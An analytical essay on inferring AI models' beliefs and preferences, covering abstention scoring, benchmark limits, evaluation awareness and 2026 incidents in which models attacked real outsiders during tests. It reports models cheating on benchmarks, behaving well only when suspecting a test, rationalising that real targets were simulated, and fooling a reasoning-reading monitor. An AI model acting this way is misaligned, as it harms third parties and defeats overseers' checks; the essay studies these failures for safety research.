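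The system may also like answering, perhaps because its training rewarded replies that sounded helpful. If giving any answer is worth an extra $b$ points to it, the threshold falls to $(c-b)/(1+c)$, which is 0.25 when $b=0.5$ and $c=1$. An observer who thinks the system cares only about its score will then conclude that the system believes its answer is probably right, when it may believe the answer is probably wrong. A system can also dislike mistakes more than the examiner does. If it values a wrong answer at one point less than the examiner does, it leaves a question blank whenever its confidence is below 0.5, even if the examiner doesn't penalise mistakes.

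Three such systems take a test of 100 questions. They estimate their own chances accurately, so they get 30 per cent of their guesses right.

| What the system values | Answers it is sure of | Answers it is 30% confident of | Expected score, $c=0$ | Expected score, $c=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the score | 60 | 40 | 72 | 60 |
| The score, and answering at 0.5 | 60 | 40 | 72 | 44 |
| The score, and avoiding mistakes at 1 | 72 | 28 | 72 | 72 |

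A cautious system, one that likes answering and one that values only the score all have the same accuracy when mistakes carry no penalty, although the cautious system knows 12 more answers than the others. When each mistake loses a point, the system that likes answering keeps guessing and scores 16 points less than the one that values only the score. These two systems know exactly the same things, but an observer might conclude that the one that likes answering knows less.

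The examiner can measure the taste for answering by including questions with known odds, as Andersen and colleagues did with their lotteries. Suppose we ask for the colour of a ball drawn from a bag with equal numbers of red and blue balls. Either answer has an even chance of being right, so a system that values only its score stops answering when $c$ reaches 1, while the system with $b=0.5$ continues until $c$ reaches 2. We can then correct for this taste on the other questions, provided the system likes answering them just as much.

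Larger rewards and penalties also help. If a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, the threshold for the system with $b=0.5$ rises from 0.25 to 0.475. This works only if the system values points, and a language model may not value them just because we tell it the scoring rule.

### What competence reveals

A high score on new and varied questions is good evidence that a system has the relevant information, whatever its goals, because knowledge is hard to fake. Someone who guesses at 20 questions with four options each has less than one chance in a trillion of getting them all right. A low score may be due to ignorance, caution, lack of effort or a deliberate attempt to hide what the system knows.

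The main reason to think that broad competence is informative about beliefs is that an agent must know how its environment works to succeed at many different tasks. Richens and colleagues proved a precise version of this claim for agents that succeed at enough multi-step goals, but few benchmarks set goals of that kind. A system that repairs a program correctly must know something about how the program works, but its success doesn't show what probability it assigned to the repair failing.

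The observer also has to rule out that the system saw the answers in training or cheated. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models sometimes searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software for leaks. More capable models did not consistently try this more or less often than weaker ones, and the institute concluded that cheating depends largely on how developers train a model.

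Two systems may be equally able to solve a problem, but one may try to solve it while the other looks for an existing answer. If the benchmark scores only the final answer, both can get full marks, and we would have to read the record of what each one did to tell them apart.

### The preferences of a chess program

Some people infer from a system's success that it must have preferences about the world at large. They argue that a useful system won't let others exploit it, so it must maximise expected utility and will therefore always want more resources and control.

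Even a very high chess rating doesn't show whether a program would do anything to win. The best chess programs beat every human player, but they consider only legal moves. Such a program never tries to distract its opponent or tamper with the clock, even if that would improve its chances, because those actions aren't among its options. We can describe it as maximising the probability of a win, but this description also fits a program that would do anything to win and happens to have access only to the board. Both would play the same games and so get the same rating. To find out which one we have, we would have to give the program some other way to win and see whether it took it.

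Avoiding exploitation doesn't require preferences about everything either. The shopper who paid a penny for each of three swaps ended up with the apple she started with. She could have protected herself by refusing any swap that, together with earlier ones, would leave her with the same fruit and less money. She can follow this rule without any view on whether plums are better than pears.

An agent can also have preferences about its own actions. Suppose one trading program makes whatever trade it expects to be most profitable, and another makes the same trade if it is legal and otherwise does nothing. In a year when those trades are all legal, the two programs make identical trades and identical profits. The second program is useful, unlike Shah's twitching robot, but both maximise utility functions that reward them for particular actions.

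This argument shows that skill at a task doesn't imply preferences beyond it, but not that any particular system lacks such preferences. The designers of a chess program decide which options it compares, whereas a language model with access to a computer can do almost anything a person could do by typing. Training may also encourage broader aims. Rewarding a trading program for its daily profit is much easier than rewarding it for obeying the law, since a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal.

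### From scores to other work

A benchmark score may be a poor guide even if we want to predict only how well a system will work, and not what it wants. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) introduced GDPval, a benchmark based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had an average of 14 years of experience. They found that the best models were approaching industry experts in the quality of their work.

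A year later, staff at the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from their own jobs, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results as they would a colleague's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met about two thirds of the requirements on average. A report that meets most of its requirements may still be unusable, so this result doesn't mean the models could do two thirds of the job.

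Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that newer models still fell short, on every task, of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results, but on Epoch's own tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

A single index can also hide differences between benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. The software engineering score is therefore a better guide than the overall score when choosing a model for programming.

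Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks can mislead. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from older ones, rather than from people. They also tend to choose tasks that are easy to mark. And developers sometimes train a model specifically to do well on the benchmark.

Benchmarks based on real work reduce some of these problems but have others. Epoch AI reports that bankers, consultants and lawyers wrote the tasks for one such benchmark, APEX-Agents, and that reviewers used language models to help make them harder. This may make models look worse than they would at ordinary work. For another benchmark, reviewers checked that each task came with complete instructions and materials. This may make models look better, since people at work often have to find out what their employer wants. Without further evidence, we can't tell whether a score on such a benchmark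 overestimates or underestimates how well a model would do at ordinary work.

Some of the failures Hong found could come from either beliefs or preferences. In research tasks, models tended to rely on their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work. Such a model may misjudge what its employer wants, or it may know and value something else. To find out, we could ask it whether the employer would choose its version or the human one. If it correctly predicts the human one but still submits its own, it isn't mistaken about the employer's taste.

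### Good behaviour under suspicion

Developers also test whether a model will misbehave. It then matters a great deal whether the model thinks it is being tested, and the test usually provides little evidence about that.

Suppose an agent thinks it is in a test with probability $q$. If it misbehaves in a test, it loses $L$, for instance because its developers retrain it. If it misbehaves when nobody is testing it, it gains $g$. Behaving well gives it 0 either way. It therefore behaves well when

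$$qL>(1-q)g,\qquad\text{or, if } g \text{ is positive,}\qquad q>\frac{g}{L+g}.$$

An agent with good aims has nothing to gain from misconduct, so its $g$ is zero or negative and it behaves well even if it is almost sure that nobody is testing it. But an agent with bad aims also behaves well if it suspects strongly enough that it is being tested. If it stands to lose nine times as much as it could gain, a 10 per cent suspicion is enough. So good behaviour shows only that the agent's aims are good or its suspicion is above the threshold. An observer who puts no limit on the agent's prior can always choose a $q$ high enough to explain a perfect record. Coherence tests can't distinguish these cases, because an agent that behaves well only when it suspects a test can still be consistent.

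We can try to lower $q$ by making the test look more like ordinary use. Suppose one agent has $L=9$ and $g=1$, so its threshold is 0.1, and another has $L=1$ and $g=1$, so its threshold is 0.5. If a more realistic test lowers their suspicion from 0.6 to 0.2, the second agent misbehaves, but the first still passes, even though it would misbehave in ordinary use if its suspicion there fell below 0.1. The same problem can arise without the agent doing this calculation, because training might have given it a habit of behaving well in situations that resemble tests.

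In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could tell tests from real use. In later tests of this kind, UK AISI found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 sabotaged the research of its own accord. UK AISI called this encouraging, but couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

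This suspicion is now very common. In the tests behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This figure isn't an estimate of $q$, because a model can consider a possibility without believing it. But a model with a lot to lose needs only a slight suspicion to act as if it were being tested.

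In 43 per cent of Anthropic's automated audits, a reviewer with tools for reading Mythos 5.2's internal activity found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models ranged from 32 to 36 per cent. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that these figures don't measure how the choices changed. Suspecting a test could make a model more careful, or less careful because nothing seems to be at stake.

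Ideally, a model would behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, a property called evaluation invariance. In the formula above, an agent that behaves well at every value of $q$, including 0, can't have a positive $g$. Anthropic asks Claude for this consistency in its written guidance, but an experimenter would have to widely vary how strongly Claude suspects a test to confirm that Claude has it.

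### Replaying an attack on a real person

So far, suspicion has made misconduct less attractive. A different belief can make it more attractive, namely that the people affected aren't real. Suppose completing a task is worth $t$ to an agent, harming a real person costs it $h$, and it thinks the person is real with probability $r$. It will cause the harm if

$$t>rh.$$

If $h$ is ten times $t$, the agent goes ahead only when $r$ is below 0.1. If $h$ is half of $t$, it goes ahead even when it is certain that the person is real. We can't tell from a single attack which kind of agent we are dealing with.

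This became a practical question in July 2026, when UK AISI was testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it tried to get harmful code into a stranger's software project. Nobody was harmed, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the testers couldn't at first say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional test.

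In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation. During a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the target was a real person unconnected to the test and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

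With about four added statements, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of its task. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 statements.

The model said that the target was real and attacked anyway, which would show that $t$ is greater than $h$ if its answers expressed the belief that guided its actions. They may not, because the model gave them in separate conversations and often described the target as simulated while attacking. The answers also depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they had said it would do so. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between words and actions in just three.

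When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 samples, though it is alarming that it continued at all. Facts about who would suffer had changed what the model said, but the explicit instruction usually stopped the attack. If the model was weighing the downsides of attacking, it seems to have given more weight to disobeying a direct instruction than to harming a stranger.

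Mythos 5's belief that the target was simulated is harder to defend because of how the model treated the evidence. It might reasonably have started out almost certain, since it was taking part in an exercise and most things in exercises are simulated. But it often inferred that the target was itself an AI because the target's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. By Bayes' rule, such a file should change the odds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Human programmers who use AI assistants keep these files too, so it should have made little difference.

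Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 such faulty arguments, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated. Some were circular, such as the argument that the exercise must have a solution and attacking this person was the only route left, so the person must be part of the exercise. Claims that the target was simulated also became more likely as the model went further with the task.

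Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, and think the motive was probably to complete the task. If they are right, we can't recover the model's preferences by changing the evidence and assuming its beliefs follow, because those beliefs depend partly on what it wants to do. We met a similar problem with the suspicious bettor, who expected a different urn for each bet.

They then tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. The table gives the share of runs in which each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outsider, and the main reason it gave in its reasoning when it didn't.

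| Model | Attempted the final step | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
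| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to be too difficult, so it might attack if attacking were easier. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons, but Anthropic's newer models also suspected they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. The researchers therefore couldn't say with confidence whether the newer models had better aims or were better at recognising a test.

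GPT-6 Astra is difficult to interpret for the opposite reason. In 89 per cent of runs, it correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but they are weaker evidence of what it would do to somebody it believed to be real.

### Models that discounted evidence of reality

Anthropic had similar incidents in its own tests. In four of them, it told Claude models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet, where they broke into outsiders' systems. In July 2026, Anthropic suggested that the models had believed their targets were part of a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. By then it had replayed three of the incidents with changes to the evidence, and the three models responded differently.

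Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. When Anthropic interrupted replays to question it, it said 89 per cent of the time that the company was real, and 75 per cent of the time that it had permission. Given further evidence that the company was real, it still acted against the company in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 per cent before. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and a note from the operator of the test reduced it to zero. So its actions depended on whether it believed it had permission, and hardly at all on whether it believed the company was real. The model seems to have cared about having permission, but not enough to check. When Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it always admitted that it had none.

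An unreleased research model's beliefs about whether its situation was real affected its actions. It had spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. The model classed only 31 per cent of the evidence as pointing to the real internet, while another copy, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, classed 66 per cent that way. Near the end, the model recognised a real company and stopped. In replays from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always stopped when Anthropic wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never stopped when Anthropic wrote that it was simulated.

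This is the assessment's most direct evidence about preferences, because Anthropic set the stated belief and then watched what the model did. The model apparently preferred not to attack real companies, but misread the evidence in a way that let it continue. Even here, the inserted sentence may have worked partly as a hint about what to do.

The available options also affected behaviour. When Anthropic gave the research model a way to end the task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its original target. An early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times, but the command didn't work, and it went on to break into an outsider's system. An observer who saw only the break-in might conclude that the model preferred attacking to giving up, even though it had no working way to give up.

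Mythos 5 is the hardest to explain. It published a harmful software package while insisting that the internet around it was simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown each result in isolation, judged that 79 per cent came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged that the systems were real for only 1 per cent of its actions. In replays of the point where it committed to the plan, stronger hints that the internet was real raised the share in which it said so from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet it took unauthorised action about 45 per cent of the time with or without those hints.

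Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route when the latest result included an unambiguous statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. This suggests that it may have cared whether its targets were real, which we might have doubted from the earlier evidence alone. The finding seems to conflict with UK AISI's replays, in which the model kept attacking after reading that its target was real.

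The difference may depend on when Mythos 5 read the information. Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems its task covered. It stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when it had taken three more turns after the reminder. UK AISI had put its statements in a summary of earlier work, where they may have had less influence than a new result. An expected-utility maximiser's choice wouldn't depend on how recently it had read a fact it still remembered. No fixed pair of beliefs and utilities therefore fits Mythos 5 very well, and an observer who assumes one will get different answers from different replays.

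Its answers to questions were also unstable. It admitted possible harm in 27 per cent of cases when Anthropic said that its answer would stay private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. In one replay, it put the chance that its target was real at 5 per cent. By the formula above, going ahead at those odds makes sense only if it considered harming a real target less than 20 times as bad as completing the task was good. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent and added that its next step was only preparatory, but it didn't defend the trade-off.

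Readings of the model's internal activity gave some hints of doubts it had not expressed. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model called the environment simulated, one tool for reading this activity produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. But the tool's descriptions can contain made-up details, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

Observers who take a model's stated beliefs at face value can reach the wrong conclusion about its conduct. Anthropic tested one of its automated monitors on the Mythos 5 incident. When the monitor could read the model's reasoning, it flagged about 1 per cent of the actions because it accepted the model's view that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. In the research model's case, the monitor could detect the harm only because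 the model had described it.

Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare models. In its version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. The newer models did so only after correctly saying that their surroundings were simulated. In UK AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attempted the final step of an attack in 1 per cent of runs or fewer. Anthropic counted more kinds of misconduct than UK AISI did, including creating a fake identity, and used an automated examiner that tried to provoke misconduct. Neither set of results measures how often these models would attack somebody they believed to be real.
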